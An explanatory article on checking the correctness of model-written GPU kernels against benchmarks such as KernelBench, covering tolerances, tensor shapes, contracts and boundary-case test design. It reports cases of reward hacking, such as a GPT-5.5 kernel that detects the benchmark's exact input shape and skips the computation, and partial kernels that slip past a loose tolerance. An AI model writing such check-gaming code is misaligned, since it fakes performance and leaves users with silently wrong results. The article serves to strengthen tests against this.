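# Testing optimized kernels across tensor shapes, data types and edge cases

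## Optimized kernels and how their correctness is checked

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one tensor operation, or several fused into one, on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar accelerator. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a vector (one dimension) or a matrix (two). Neural networks consist almost entirely of tensor operations, so faster kernels lower the cost of training and running them. An optimized kernel should produce the same result as the reference implementation, a slower, trusted program.

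Language models now write many optimized kernels, which are usually accepted as correct if they pass an automatic test on a handful of inputs. A kernel that works on those inputs but fails on others will pass, and it may be faster because it skips part of the computation. The main way to catch such a kernel is to vary the sizes, data types and values of the test inputs.

### Threads, blocks and the leftover tile

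A GPU runs thousands of threads at once. All of them execute the same code on different data, and the programmer groups them into blocks of a fixed size. The launch post for a widely used kernel benchmark from Stanford, the Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, prints a simple model-written kernel that adds two vectors. In outline, each thread does this:

```
i = block_number * 256 + thread_number
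if i < n:
    out[i] = a[i] + b[i]
```

Each block has 256 threads and covers 256 neighbouring elements, a piece of the tensor called a tile. For a vector of 1,000 elements, the program divides 1,000 by 256, rounds up, and launches four blocks, or 1,024 threads. The first three tiles are full, but the fourth holds only 232 elements, so its last 24 threads have no element to process. The guard `i < n` keeps those threads from reading or writing past the end of the vector. In Triton, a Python-based language for kernels, the programmer writes the guard as a mask, which has one true-or-false value per position in the tile and switches off loads and stores beyond the edge.

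Two mistakes are easy to make here. Rounding down launches three blocks and leaves 232 results uncomputed. Dropping the guard lets 24 threads write outside the output, which may crash the program, overwrite other data, or do no visible harm if the memory is unused. Neither mistake changes anything with a vector of 1,024 elements. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) planted thousands of faults in correct kernels and found that a common reason faults went undetected was that the benchmark's sizes line up with the blocks, so the code for the leftover tile never runs.

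### Shape, stride and dtype in a row sum

A kernel that adds up each row of a matrix needs the matrix's shape and strides. The shape lists the size of each dimension, so a matrix with 4 rows and 1,000 columns has shape (4, 1000). Memory is a single sequence of positions, and the strides give the number of positions between neighbouring elements along each dimension. If the matrix is stored row after row, its strides are (1000, 1), and the element in row i and column j is at position 1000·i + j. Transposing the matrix in PyTorch, the machine-learning library in which most reference implementations are written, moves no data and only swaps these numbers, giving shape (1000, 4) and strides (1, 1000). A kernel written only for rows whose elements are adjacent in memory will then add up the wrong numbers without raising an error.

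The dtype is the number format of a tensor's elements. fp32 uses 32 bits per number. Both fp16 and bf16 use 16, which halves the data a kernel has to move but reduces precision. For example, bf16 uses 7 bits for the fractional part of a number, while fp32 uses 23. Dtypes also include integer formats, such as int64.

The reference implementation of the row sum is a single line of PyTorch, `torch.sum(x, dim=1)`. An optimized kernel might give each row its own block, read the row tile by tile, and keep the running total in the GPU's fastest memory. Much of the gain from good kernels comes from moving less data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, describe a kernel by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for GELU, a smooth activation function. PyTorch computed it in seven separate kernels, each reading from and writing to main memory. The generated kernel did all the arithmetic in one pass,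 loading four elements at a time, and ran 8.5 times as fast. (Loading by fours brings its own leftover whenever the length is not a multiple of four.)

Speedup is the reference's running time divided by the kernel's, so a kernel that takes 1 millisecond when the reference takes 2 has a speedup of 2. A speedup reward is a training or selection score that increases with speedup and is given only to kernels that pass the correctness check. In the simplest form, the reward equals the speedup if the kernel passes and zero if it fails.

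### KernelBench's check, step by step

The benchmark that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *KernelBench* contains 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole network architectures. Each task is a short PyTorch file. The row sum would look like this in the same format:

```python
class Model(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.sum(x, dim=1)

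def get_inputs():
    return [torch.rand(4096, 1000)]
```

The class `Model` is the reference. The function `get_inputs()` creates inputs of fixed shapes and fills them with new random numbers at each call. The numbers come from a standard normal distribution in some tasks and a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 in others. `get_init_inputs()` supplies the arguments for the class's constructor. A language model receives this file and writes a replacement class, `ModelNew`, that contains a custom kernel.

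The evaluation program compiles `ModelNew`, calls `get_inputs()`, and runs both the reference and `ModelNew` on the same inputs. It compares the shapes of the two outputs and then their values. The outputs must match on five random draws of inputs before the program measures speed. It then does a few warm-up runs, times 100 runs of each version, and calculates the speedup from the average times. The benchmark's main score, fast_p, is the fraction of tasks on which a model's kernel is both correct and more than p times as fast as the reference.

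Ouyang and colleagues tested whether five draws are enough by running 100 generated kernels with five draws and with a hundred. Fifty kernels matched the reference on every draw, 19 gave wrong values on every draw, and the other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned the wrong shape. The extra 95 draws therefore changed no verdict. This is good evidence that more draws from the same generator add little, but it doesn't show how the kernels behave on other shapes or other kinds of values, because every draw came from the same `get_inputs()`.

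The single shape was a deliberate choice. According to the Scaling Intelligence Lab, the aim was to produce specialized kernels cheaply, and a kernel tuned to one size can often outperform a general one, so the check covers only the listed sizes. However, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of tests for AI agents, criticizes KernelBench for not varying shapes or memory layouts and reports that the benchmark overestimated the correctness rate of generated kernels by 31%.

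Running the reference before the new kernel has also let faulty kernels pass. PyTorch reuses memory, so after a program releases a tensor, the next one it allocates may get the same memory with the old values still in it. The new kernel's output tensor could therefore contain the right answer before the kernel writes to it. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a language model on KernelBench tasks, describes a kernel that passed even though it computed only part of its output. The evaluation group METR believes it encountered the same fault in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), where it discarded one suspiciously fast solution because it had apparently reused the reference's answer.

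### The comparison rule and its versions

Two correct kernels rarely agree to the last digit. Computers round after every floating-point addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. Even within one library, PyTorch's notes on numerical accuracy warn, summing a whole tensor and then taking a slice need not match, bit for bit, taking the slice and then summing it. The comparison therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. KernelBench uses the PyTorch function `torch.allclose`, which returns true only if every pair of elements x and y satisfies

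|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|

Here atol is an absolute tolerance, which matters most for numbers near zero, and rtol is a relative tolerance, so the error it allows grows with the size of y.

Suppose a row of 1,000 numbers sums to 500.00 in the reference, and the absolute and relative tolerances are both 0.01. A kernel that skips the leftover tile adds only 768 of the numbers and returns, say, 384.00. The difference is 116 and the allowance is 0.01 + 0.01 × 384.00 = 3.85, so the result fails. Another kernel stops one step early, misses a last number of 0.60, and returns 499.40. The difference is 0.60 and the allowance is 5.004, so the result passes even though the kernel is wrong. With both tolerances at 0.0001, the allowance is about 0.05 and the same result fails.

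KernelBench has used both settings. Its launch post sets each tolerance to 0.01, described there as generous, to leave room for lower precision and alternative algorithms. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, September 2026) quotes later code that sets the tolerances by dtype, with 0.0001 for fp32 and 0.01 for fp16 and bf16. The quoted call passes the reference output first and the kernel's output second. This reverses the usual order, because the second argument is meant to be the expected value, as drisspg (2025) explains in a walk-through of the formula. The relative allowance therefore scales with the kernel's output instead of the reference's. This makes little difference at these tolerances. In the row-sum example, it raises the largest accepted answer from 505.01 to 505.06.

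The tasks have also changed. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged many tensors, because some operations finished so quickly that kernel launch overhead dominated the measured time, and it repaired tasks whose outputs barely depended on their inputs. It also added an optional generator that draws inputs from several distributions. Studies of "the KernelBench check" have therefore measured different things, and their tolerances alone differ by a factor of a hundred. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used two tolerance settings for fp32 within one study.

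| Study | Tolerance (atol = rtol) | Where the study applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 0.01 | Their score for the official check |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.001 for fp32 | Their own stricter tests; they give 0.0001 as the KernelBench default |
| Li and colleagues | 0.0001 for fp32, 0.01 for fp16 and bf16 | Tests of released kernels |
| Li and colleagues | 0.01 | First screening of planted faults, in fp32 |
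| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.01 | KernelBench's own check, run in bf16 |

Du and colleagues found that the check missed one in six planted faults. This is the best-known figure for the check's weakness, but it applies to the 0.01 setting. The current fp32 setting should catch some of the missed faults.

### When the check gates a reward

A gap in a benchmark's check does little harm if kernels exploit it only by accident, since a few wrong kernels count as right and the average shifts slightly. The gap matters more under a speedup reward, which ranks the kernels that pass by speed, because skipping work is a reliable way to be fast. Suppose 1,000 kernels pass, of which 999 are correct with speedups of up to 3, and one does almost none of the work and runs 200 times as fast. Only 0.1% of the accepted kernels are wrong, but the wrong one ranks first.

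Training repeats that selection many times. Du and colleagues write that a model rewarded through a weak check learns to write kernels that pass, even if they contain errors the check can't detect. Supplying rewards for training is an ordinary use of KernelBench. Its documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *KernelBench* page, lists a ready-made integration that converts its verdicts into rewards for reinforcement learning. The problem can also occur without training. In the workflows that Li and colleagues describe, a search program feeds the measured speed of accepted kernels back to the model, so a wrong kernel that passes can influence the next round.

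Agarwal and colleagues ran into this without using any reward. Two of their generated kernels for softmax, an operation that rescales each row into positive numbers summing to 1, passed the check while doing the wrong computation. They noticed one because its 283x speedup was physically impossible for that operation. The other had a believable speedup of 1.74x, and for two days they thought it was their best result.

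### Shape-specialized and partial kernels

Most of the difficulty in testing kernels comes from two kinds of failure. A shape-specialized kernel is written for particular sizes and may give wrong answers, refuse to run or run slowly at others. For the row sum, with a test shape of 1,000 columns, it could contain this line:

```
for j in 0 .. 999: total += x[row, j]
```

On rows of 1,000 elements this is correct. On rows of 2,000 it silently ignores half the data.

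A partial kernel does only part of the required computation, or handles only part of the required inputs. One for the row sum could read half of each row and double the result:

```
total = 2 * sum(x[row, 0 .. n/2 - 1])
```

The shortcut is wrong at every size, but it comes close on long rows of random numbers. If a row holds 1,048,576 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the true sum is near 524,000 and the shortcut typically misses it by about 300. A relative tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of more than 5,000, so every row passes. A tolerance of 0.0001 allows an error of about 52, so most rows fail.

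GPT-5.5 wrote a fused kernel, reported by Zhang and colleagues, that passed testing even though its loop stops at 64 channels, the number in the task. The fixed bound lets the compiler unroll the loop and keep every intermediate value in registers, and the kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Given more than 64 channels, it would skip the extra ones. Two language models that audited the code labelled it a hack. Zhang and colleagues overruled them, arguing that fast CUDA kernels (those written in NVIDIA's GPU language) get their speed by fixing sizes in advance. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) starts from the opposite premise, that offering a kernel as an implementation of an operation implies that it works for every shape the operation accepts. Tests cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about which shapes the kernel was supposed to handle.

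The two softmax kernels that Agarwal and colleagues caught did only part of the required computation. The more plausible one applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 elements in rows of 393,216, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output. Both passed the correctness check because the correct values in that task are so small that even an output of all zeros falls within the tolerance.

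A kernel can also skip the required computation only when the input has a particular shape. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, GPT-5.5 produced code that checks for the exact shape of the benchmark's input, 4,096 by 393,216, and returns that input unchanged. The benchmark's values are never negative, so the output is correct, and the recorded speedup was 374x. At any other shape the code runs a real ReLU kernel, so testing only new shapes would miss the error. A test needs negative numbers at the original shape to expose it.

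## Deciding which inputs a kernel must handle

Whether a kernel is correct depends on its contract, which states the inputs the kernel must handle and the behaviour required on them. For example, a kernel that sums only the first 1,000 elements of each row is faulty if the contract allows longer rows and correct otherwise. Without a contract, a failed test may mean either that the kernel is wrong or that the test demanded something the kernel didn't have to do.

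A short description of a kernel can leave much unspecified. *Kernel Contracts*, Cooper Veit's proposal for specifying kernel behavior, describes four different kernels that all fit the claim "supports FP8" (8-bit floating point). They differ in which of two FP8 formats they read, the precision of their running totals and their output format, so their results agree only to within about 0.01. A test that compared them with each other at a tolerance of 0.00001 would report three of them as buggy.

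A program that searches for faster kernels can also exploit gaps in a task description. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) built *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of 235 kernel tasks, at NVIDIA. Before release, they ran an AI agent on every candidate task and dropped those where it reached high speedups by exploiting an ambiguity in the definition instead of writing a faster kernel. *KernelShift* (2026), another benchmark, uses an agent to write its task definitions. The agent's instructions list the facts a definition needs, such as which dimensions vary and which dtypes apply, and require it to ask for any missing fact before generating anything.

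### What a contract has to settle

| Item | What the contract must state |
|---|---|
| Shapes | Which dimensions are fixed, which vary, and within what limits |
| Strides | Whether neighbouring elements must be adjacent in memory |
| Dtypes | Which number formats the kernel accepts and returns |
| Non-finite values | What the kernel does with infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0) |
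| Changes to the inputs | Whether the kernel may overwrite them |
| Determinism | Whether repeated runs must agree to the last bit |
| Gradients | Whether the kernel must also work in training, which needs derivatives |
| Unsupported input | Whether the kernel raises an error, falls back to a library or computes anyway |

A task definition can leave open how a kernel should handle inputs that differ from those it describes. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) collected and defined kernel tasks from language models running in serving software. The definitions printed in the paper give every tensor's shape and dtype but not its strides. One task multiplies an fp16 matrix with 4,096 columns by the transpose of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a kernel that was correct on every test input, and both kernels raise an error if a fixed size is wrong. GPT-5's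 kernel converts any other dtype to fp16 and copies a non-contiguous tensor into contiguous memory before computing, while Gemini's raises an error in both cases. A caller who passes fp32 matrices therefore gets a less precise answer without warning from GPT-5's kernel and an error from Gemini's, and both behaviours are consistent with the definition.

Existing checks handle non-finite values differently. CUDA's `fmaxf` returns the other argument when one argument is NaN, so a ReLU built on it turns NaN into 0, while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. Zhang and colleagues call such differences arguable and don't count them as hacks. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, count them as violations because they require the output's non-finite positions to match the reference's. Xing and colleagues reject any output that contains a NaN or an infinity,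 so they would reject even one that matches the reference. No ReLU kernel could satisfy both of the last two rules on an input containing a NaN.

Making a kernel deterministic can slow it down. When many threads add to one shared total, the order of the additions can change from run to run, and the last digits of the total change with it. *Kernel Contracts* lets a kernel's author declare one of three levels of determinism. These are identical bits, agreement within a relative difference of 0.0000001, or no guarantee. It cites a measurement on FlashAttention-3, a fast kernel for the attention operation in language models, where forcing identical results in the gradient computation reduced throughput by up to 37.9%. A test that required identical bits without warning would fail kernels whose authors had reasonably chosen speed over determinism.

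Sometimes the reference is random. One KernelBench network processes a sequence step by step and starts from random internal values if the caller supplies none. A version by Claude Sonnet starts from zeros instead. Zhang and colleagues class this as a borderline hack because, after 512 steps, the starting values changed the output by less than the tolerance they used.

Training a model requires a backward pass, which computes gradients separately from the forward pass. Ouyang and colleagues limited KernelBench to the forward pass, so a kernel there doesn't have to support gradients, even though without them it could not replace the original during training. In the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, 46 of the 235 tasks are backward passes.

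### The dispute over shapes

Zhang and colleagues test each kernel on four distributions of input values but never change the shapes. They defend this with the kernel whose loop stops at 64 channels. Its task, Problem 92 in KernelBench's second level, applies a convolution, a normalization and two activation functions, adds the convolution's output back in, and reduces 64 channels to a single number. GPT-5.5 has one thread process all the channels in a loop of this form:

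```
for c in 0 .. 63:
    if c >= C: break
    (normalize, activate, add, accumulate)
```

Here C is the actual number of channels, so the kernel is also correct for fewer than 64. Zhang and colleagues argue that using C as the loop's bound would prevent the unrolling and could cancel much of the gain from fusing the operations. Programmers also use known sizes to choose the number of threads in a block, the tile size and the amount of fast memory to reserve. Loading four numbers at once requires addresses aligned to 16 bytes, and whether they are aligned depends on the tensor's dimensions. KernelBench's prompt includes these dimensions, so using them is part of the task. Zhang and colleagues think testing at other shapes would measure robustness to shape changes instead of the quality of the optimization.

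Deployment also supports this position, because a trained model's weights fix many sizes permanently. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) shows that tuning a kernel to its input size can make it faster. In its tests, language models wrote CUDA kernels for three operations at ten input sizes. The models reused a few tile settings regardless of size, with three values covering up to 78% of the matrix-multiplication kernels, which made kernels up to 1.76 times slower than the best settings did. However, a tile setting chosen for one size can still give correct answers at others, whereas the bound of 64 changes the answer.

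The opposing argument is that a kernel written for a KernelBench task is meant to replace a PyTorch module, and the module accepts any number of channels. A programmer who swaps in the kernel and later builds a network with 128 channels gets a wrong result and no error. The size that fails need not be unusual. Zhang and colleagues also accepted a GPT-5.5 kernel that sums only the first 128 terms, because the benchmark's test sets the embedding size to 128. The reference, an image-recognition network, has a default embedding size of 512, so anyone who created the network with that default would get sums with three quarters of their terms missing.

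Shah and Shrestha state the general principle that the reference defines the contract for a kernel offered as a drop-in replacement. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels with good scores in isolated tests routinely do worse in real serving software, and attributes this partly to synthetic inputs and simplified interfaces. This is a practical reason to test kernels where people will use them, but the finding doesn't isolate the effect of shape.

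The two language models labelled the 64-channel kernel a hack because they were instructed to check whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, not just the shapes in the test. Zhang and colleagues based their verdict on the benchmark's stated sizes.

Speed justifies the fixed bound but not the missing error. A single comparison before launch could raise an error if C exceeds 64, which would prevent the silent wrong answer and keep the unrolled loop. With that check in place, most of the dispute is about how wide a range of inputs the kernel's author should support.

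### An exact shape, a guarded range or the full domain

The narrowest workable contract covers one exact shape. It suits a kernel built for one layer of one model, and KernelBench's own check tests each kernel at only one shape. Under this contract, a tester can't demand correct results at other shapes, but the contract can still require the kernel to raise an error when it receives them.

A wider contract covers a range of inputs and requires a check at the limits of that range. Xing and colleagues mark each dimension in a definition as constant or variable. For one matrix multiplication from the language model Qwen3 30B, the definition fixes two sizes at 128 and 2,048 and lets the number of rows vary. They deliberately keep definitions narrow, with no optional inputs or switches, and write a second definition if the behaviour has to differ. This leaves the most room for optimization and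 makes it clear which kernel applies to a call. Lin and colleagues use an extended version of the format, in which an expression can also define a dimension. They typically test around 16 shapes per task.

The broadest requirement is that a kernel handle every input the original operation accepts. Lin and colleagues describe BackendBench, a benchmark that tests kernels for 271 PyTorch operators with PyTorch's own test suites. Its goal is to add the generated kernels to PyTorch itself, so they must handle any input that users can pass to the original operator.

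Several narrow kernels can also cover a wide contract together. The software by Xing and colleagues looks up the fastest validated kernel for the shapes in each call, with the original function as a fallback. The lookup adds 1 to 2 microseconds. A guarded range is therefore a sensible default for generated kernels, because it allows nearly all the specialization needed for speed and a tester can check every size inside and outside it.

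### From a property to a yes-or-no check

*Kernel Contracts* divides a contract into eight parts: an identifier, the operations covered, the conditions on the input, the required relation between output and reference, the tolerance, the reference, the measurement procedure, and the pattern of failure that marks a violation. It defines twelve classes of contract, grouped into four families.

| Family | Properties |
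|---|---|
| Precision | Running totals keep their declared precision; the kernel avoids unstable formulas; it treats the tiniest numbers as declared; scale factors in low-precision training don't affect the result |
| Ordering | The order of summation has a bounded effect; repeated runs agree as declared; the number of processors sharing the work doesn't affect the result |
| Compilation | A fused kernel matches the separate operations; every tuning setting gives the same result; the kernel works at every shape in its declared class |
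| Exceptional values | The kernel treats NaN and infinities as declared; it treats out-of-range indices as declared |

Many of these classes have no single required behaviour, so the kernel's behaviour must be declared. For an index outside a tensor, the declared policy may be to raise an error, use the nearest valid index, return zero or treat the result as undefined. *Kernel Contracts* cites a comparison in which an AMD accelerator returned plausible values in about 1,700 cases where NVIDIA and Intel hardware raised errors. According to the paper, those values followed none of the four policies, which a test can detect without deciding which policy is best.

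The FlashAttention-3 example shows how to turn a property into a check. The input condition limits the size of each attention head to 64, 128 or 256. The required behaviour at any other size is an error. The measurement tries each permitted size and its two neighbours, for instance 63, 64 and 65. As printed, however, the measurement also accepts a size that "silently fails", which the contract is meant to forbid. A usable version would require an error at every unsupported size.

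Each contract also needs three trial kernels to show that its check works. One is correct, one is obviously broken, and one passes ordinary tests but violates the contract, such as an attention kernel that computes its softmax in fp16 where the contract requires fp32. If the third kernel passes the check, either the check is too weak or the contract is wrong.

Shah and Shrestha turned the taxonomy into a program with twelve checks. Some need no tolerance. One puts NaN and infinities at known positions in the input and requires the positions and signs of the output's non-finite values to match the reference exactly. Another runs the kernel five times and compares the outputs byte by byte. Other checks, such as correctness at new shapes, need a tolerance because they compare ordinary numbers. Inputs that the reference cannot run don't count against the kernel, and the gradient check doesn't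 apply to forward-only kernels.

### An overwritten input and an added constant

Li and colleagues describe two kernels that passed tests on five randomly drawn inputs but failed broader tests. Both come from CUDA-L1, a published collection of model-written code. Whether either kernel is faulty depends on which inputs it had to handle, and nobody had specified that.

The first replaces PyTorch's `relu`, which writes its result to a new tensor, with `relu_`, which overwrites the input. Both return the same values, and the benchmark's inputs are never negative, so `relu_` leaves the input unchanged in the original test. Li and colleagues used inputs with negative values and compared the input tensors after the call. About 805 million of 1.6 billion elements differed by more than the tolerance.

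A kernel can save memory by overwriting its input if no later step needs the original values. In a network that computes x + ReLU(x), overwriting x gives a wrong answer. For x = −3, the correct sum is −3, but if an in-place ReLU first replaces x with 0, the sum is 0. A test that compares only the kernel's returned values doesn't check whether the kernel left its input unchanged, whatever inputs the test uses.

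The second kernel divides a tensor by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all its elements. With s for that sum, the two versions are:

reference: x / √s  
replacement: x / √(s + 10⁻¹²)

Programmers often add such a constant to avoid dividing by zero. For ordinary inputs to this task, s is at least in the hundreds of millions, so the constant is lost in rounding. At s = 10⁻¹², the replacement's answer is 29% too small. For a tensor of zeros, the reference computes 0/0 and returns NaN, while the replacement returns 0.

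Li and colleagues found the difference using denormal numbers, the values closest to zero, which in fp32 are smaller than about 10⁻³⁸. The infinities in the two outputs did not match at any of the 1,879,048,192 positions. The saved record does not show which output held them, but it was probably the reference, because the squares are too small for fp32 and round to zero, so the reference divides by zero. The replacement multiplies by a million and returns a tiny finite number. If all the elements were equal, the exact answer would be about 0.000023, so both outputs would be wrong.

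The verdict depends on which of three reasonable contracts applies. If the kernel must match the PyTorch module, the replacement fails. If it must match the exact result, computed in a more precise format, both the replacement and the module fail. If the contract covers only tensors with a norm above 0.001, the replacement passes. The ReLU difference comes from calling a PyTorch function, and the norm replacement calls PyTorch for tensors of this size, so neither case shows a defect in custom GPU code.

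### An example contract for softmax

This contract covers softmax along the rows of a matrix with m rows and n columns. The reference subtracts each row's largest value, takes exponentials and divides by their sum, all in 64-bit floating point (fp64). The subtraction matters because even the exponential of 100 exceeds the largest fp32 number. The reference, the relative tolerance of 0.001 and the spread of test values follow a class in *Kernel Contracts*. The other limits are illustrative.

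| Item | Requirement | Yes-or-no check |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | m from 1 to 65,536 and n from 1 to 393,216, with fewer than 2³¹ elements in all; otherwise raise an error | Do sizes across the range match the reference, and do sizes just outside it raise an error? |
| Strides | Elements of a row adjacent in memory, with any spacing between rows; otherwise call PyTorch's softmax | Do a sliced and a transposed matrix both give correct results? |
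| Dtypes | fp32 in and out; otherwise raise an error | Do fp16 and fp64 inputs raise an error? |
| Finite values | Any finite fp32 number | Do rows spread 50 either side of several centres, including 0 and 1,000, match the reference? |
| Non-finite values | Negative infinity gives 0; a row that contains NaN or positive infinity, or only negative infinities, gives NaN throughout | Do the NaN positions match the reference exactly? |
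| Changes to the inputs | None, and the output shares no memory with the input | Are the input's bytes the same before and after the call? |
| Determinism | Identical bits on the same GPU and software | Do 100 calls on one input agree byte for byte? |
| Gradients | Forward pass only; raise an error if the caller requests gradients | Does an input marked for gradients raise an error? |
| Tolerance | Error of at most 0.001·r + 0.001/n, where r is the reference value | Is every finite output within the limit? |

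The absolute part of the tolerance shrinks as rows get longer, because the correct outputs in a row of n entries average 1/n. The partial softmax kernels that Agarwal and colleagues caught had passed because a fixed tolerance was larger than the correct values. With the shrinking tolerance, an output of all zeros always fails on a row of finite inputs, because the largest correct output is at least 1/n and the error there is at least 500 times the allowance.

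## Choosing tensor shapes and memory layouts

The example contract for softmax allows more than 7 billion different shapes, and a test suite can try perhaps a few dozen per kernel. Most of the shapes are redundant, because a kernel usually runs the same code on 300 columns as on 301. The suite needs sizes that change what the kernel does, such as those that leave a tile partly filled or make a loop run a second time. It also needs several memory layouts, since a kernel can handle every shape correctly and still read a transposed matrix in the wrong order.

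### Shared dimensions and candidate sizes

The inputs of an operation constrain each other. To multiply matrices A and B, the number of columns in A must equal the number of rows in B. If a test generator picked every size independently from five candidates, four out of five pairs of matrices could not be multiplied at all. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, solves this with a schema, in which several tensors share named dimensions:

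```
matmul
  dimensions:  M, K, N
  inputs:      A[M, K], B[K, N]
  output:      [M, N]
```

Sarkar's fuzzer, a program that generates random test inputs, picks one size for each dimension name and builds every tensor from those sizes, so both uses of K always have the same size. Each name has a list of ordinary and boundary sizes to pick from, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1025.

Five candidate sizes for each of three dimensions give 125 shapes. Random sampling can miss some sizes. In eight draws, a particular size has a 17% chance of never appearing in a particular dimension. In 30 draws, the chance is about 0.1%. A fixed list is more reliable for a short suite, because five tests are enough to use every size once in every dimension, and 25 can cover every pair of sizes for any two dimensions. Random draws can then add combinations that nobody thought to include.

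Some of the test shapes should have dimensions that all differ. In a square matrix stored row after row, the number of rows equals the distance between rows in memory, so a kernel that confuses the two still gives the right answer. The FlashInfer-Bench task with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix fixes that matrix's size, so no valid test can reveal the mistake there, but the mistake is also harmless within that task.

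The fuzzer generates every test's random numbers from one stored seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce the same shapes and values. If a model is rewarded for speedups, the seed must stay hidden from it. The fuzzer also saves each failing input and searches for the smallest shape that still fails. For one faulty softmax kernel, this was [1, 1, 3] in fp16. A case this small often points to the cause. Here, a row of three leaves one spare position in a tile of four.

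### Sizes at which the code takes a different path

For a kernel with tiles of 256 elements, the sizes around one tile each test something different:

| Size | What the kernel has to process | A fault that can show up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The program requests zero blocks, and CUDA refuses the launch |
| 1 | A single element | The kernel loads the next tile in advance without checking that there is one |
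| 255 | One tile with a spare position | Without a guard, a thread writes past the end |
| 256 | One full tile | Few, because the code for a partial tile never runs |
| 257 | A full tile and one more element | Rounding down skips the last element, or the second tile's total overwrites the first |

A tester who doesn't know the tile size can pick sizes that work for most tiles, because tile sizes are usually powers of two. *AutoKernel* (2026), a system in which an AI agent optimizes kernels, tests each kernel on 8 to 10 shapes in three dtypes and then adds the sizes 1,023, 1,537 and 4,097. A size of 4,097 leaves one element in the last tile for any power-of-two tile size from 2 to 4,096. A size of 1,023 leaves the last tile one element short of full for any from 2 to 1,024. Both ranges include all common tile sizes.

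Each dimension needs its own boundary sizes. In a matrix multiplication, a mistake in the leftover tile along M or N damages only the last rows or columns of the output. The kernel sums over K, so a mistake in the leftover tile along K affects every element.

**Empty tensors.** Summing the rows of a matrix with shape (0, 1000) should give an empty vector, and with shape (1000, 0) it should give 1,000 zeros. In the second case, a kernel that starts each total from the row's first element will read memory outside the tensor. Empty tensors occur in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. A subnetwork that receives no tokens has to multiply a matrix with zero rows. The softmax contract requires at least one row and one column, so a softmax kernel should return an error for an empty tensor.

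Some kernels choose between several implementations according to input size. The norm replacement that Li and colleagues examined switches from its custom GPU code to PyTorch above 1,048,576 elements. The benchmark's input is about 1,800 times that size, so it never tests the custom code. Conversely, small test inputs can miss errors in code for large ones. Of the 32 correctness errors that Xing and colleagues recorded for model-written kernels, 30 were compilation failures, and the few numerical errors came mainly from wrong padding calculations in code for large inputs. Testers can cover every such path by finding each size comparison with a fixed number in the source and testing just below, at and just above that number.

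**Index overflow.** A signed 32-bit integer can hold numbers up to 2,147,483,647, or 2³¹ − 1. If a kernel stores an element's index in such an integer, the next index usually wraps to −2,147,483,648. A negative index passes the guard `i < n`, so the thread accesses memory far before the start of the tensor. KernelBench's enlarged tensors come close to the limit but don't reach it. The ReLU task's input has exactly three quarters of 2³¹ elements, and the norm task's input has seven eighths. Increasing the ReLU input from 4,096 to 5,462 rows would cross the limit.

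Such tests need a lot of memory, since 2³¹ elements take 8 GiB in fp32 and the output may need the same amount. An 8-bit dtype reduces this to 2 GiB if the kernel's contract allows one. A tester can also save memory by comparing the output with the reference piece by piece, including the parts on both sides of the limit. For sums and other reductions, PyTorch can present a single stored number as a tensor of any size, so an input with more than 2³¹ elements can occupy 4 bytes. This tests whether the kernel counts elements correctly but not whether it calculates addresses correctly, because every element has the same address.

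A tensor with few elements can also trigger an overflow if its elements are far apart in memory. The first column of a matrix with 65,537 rows and 32,768 columns has only 65,537 elements, but the last is 2³¹ positions after the first. The softmax contract avoids part of this problem by excluding inputs with 2³¹ elements or more. A test of that limit would use inputs with 65,536 rows, one with 32,767 columns, which must be accepted, and one with 32,768, which must raise an error.

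### A softmax bug that depends on shape and values

Triton requires tile sizes to be powers of two, so a softmax kernel that loads a whole row into one tile has spare positions unless the row length is a power of two. A mask stops the kernel from reading memory for these positions, but each still holds a value that the programmer chooses. For softmax, that value should be −∞, because softmax exponentiates every value before summing and the exponential of −∞ is 0. Filling with 0, which is correct for a plain sum, would add e⁰ = 1 to the denominator for each spare position.

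Let S be the sum of the exponentials of the real elements, and k the number of spare lanes. The two kernels compute

correct: e^x / S  
faulty: e^x / (S + k)

Stable softmax kernels subtract the largest value first, which changes neither ratio. The relative error is k / (S + k), so the bug is visible only if k is not tiny compared with S.

| Row | Spare lanes | S | Correct first output | Faulty first output |
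|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −2, −3] | 1 | 0.553 | 0.665 | 0.237 |
| [10, 9, 8] | 1 | 33,110 | 0.66524 | 0.66522 |
| Any 256 numbers | 0 | Any | Correct | Correct |

The first row fails at any sensible tolerance. The second row has the same shape and the same correct outputs, but its error is only about 0.00002, which passes even with both tolerances at 0.0001. With 256 columns there is no spare lane, so no input values can expose the fault. A suite has to vary shapes and values together, because one that tests odd sizes only with large positive numbers, and negative numbers only at 256 columns, would miss the bug despite covering both conditions.

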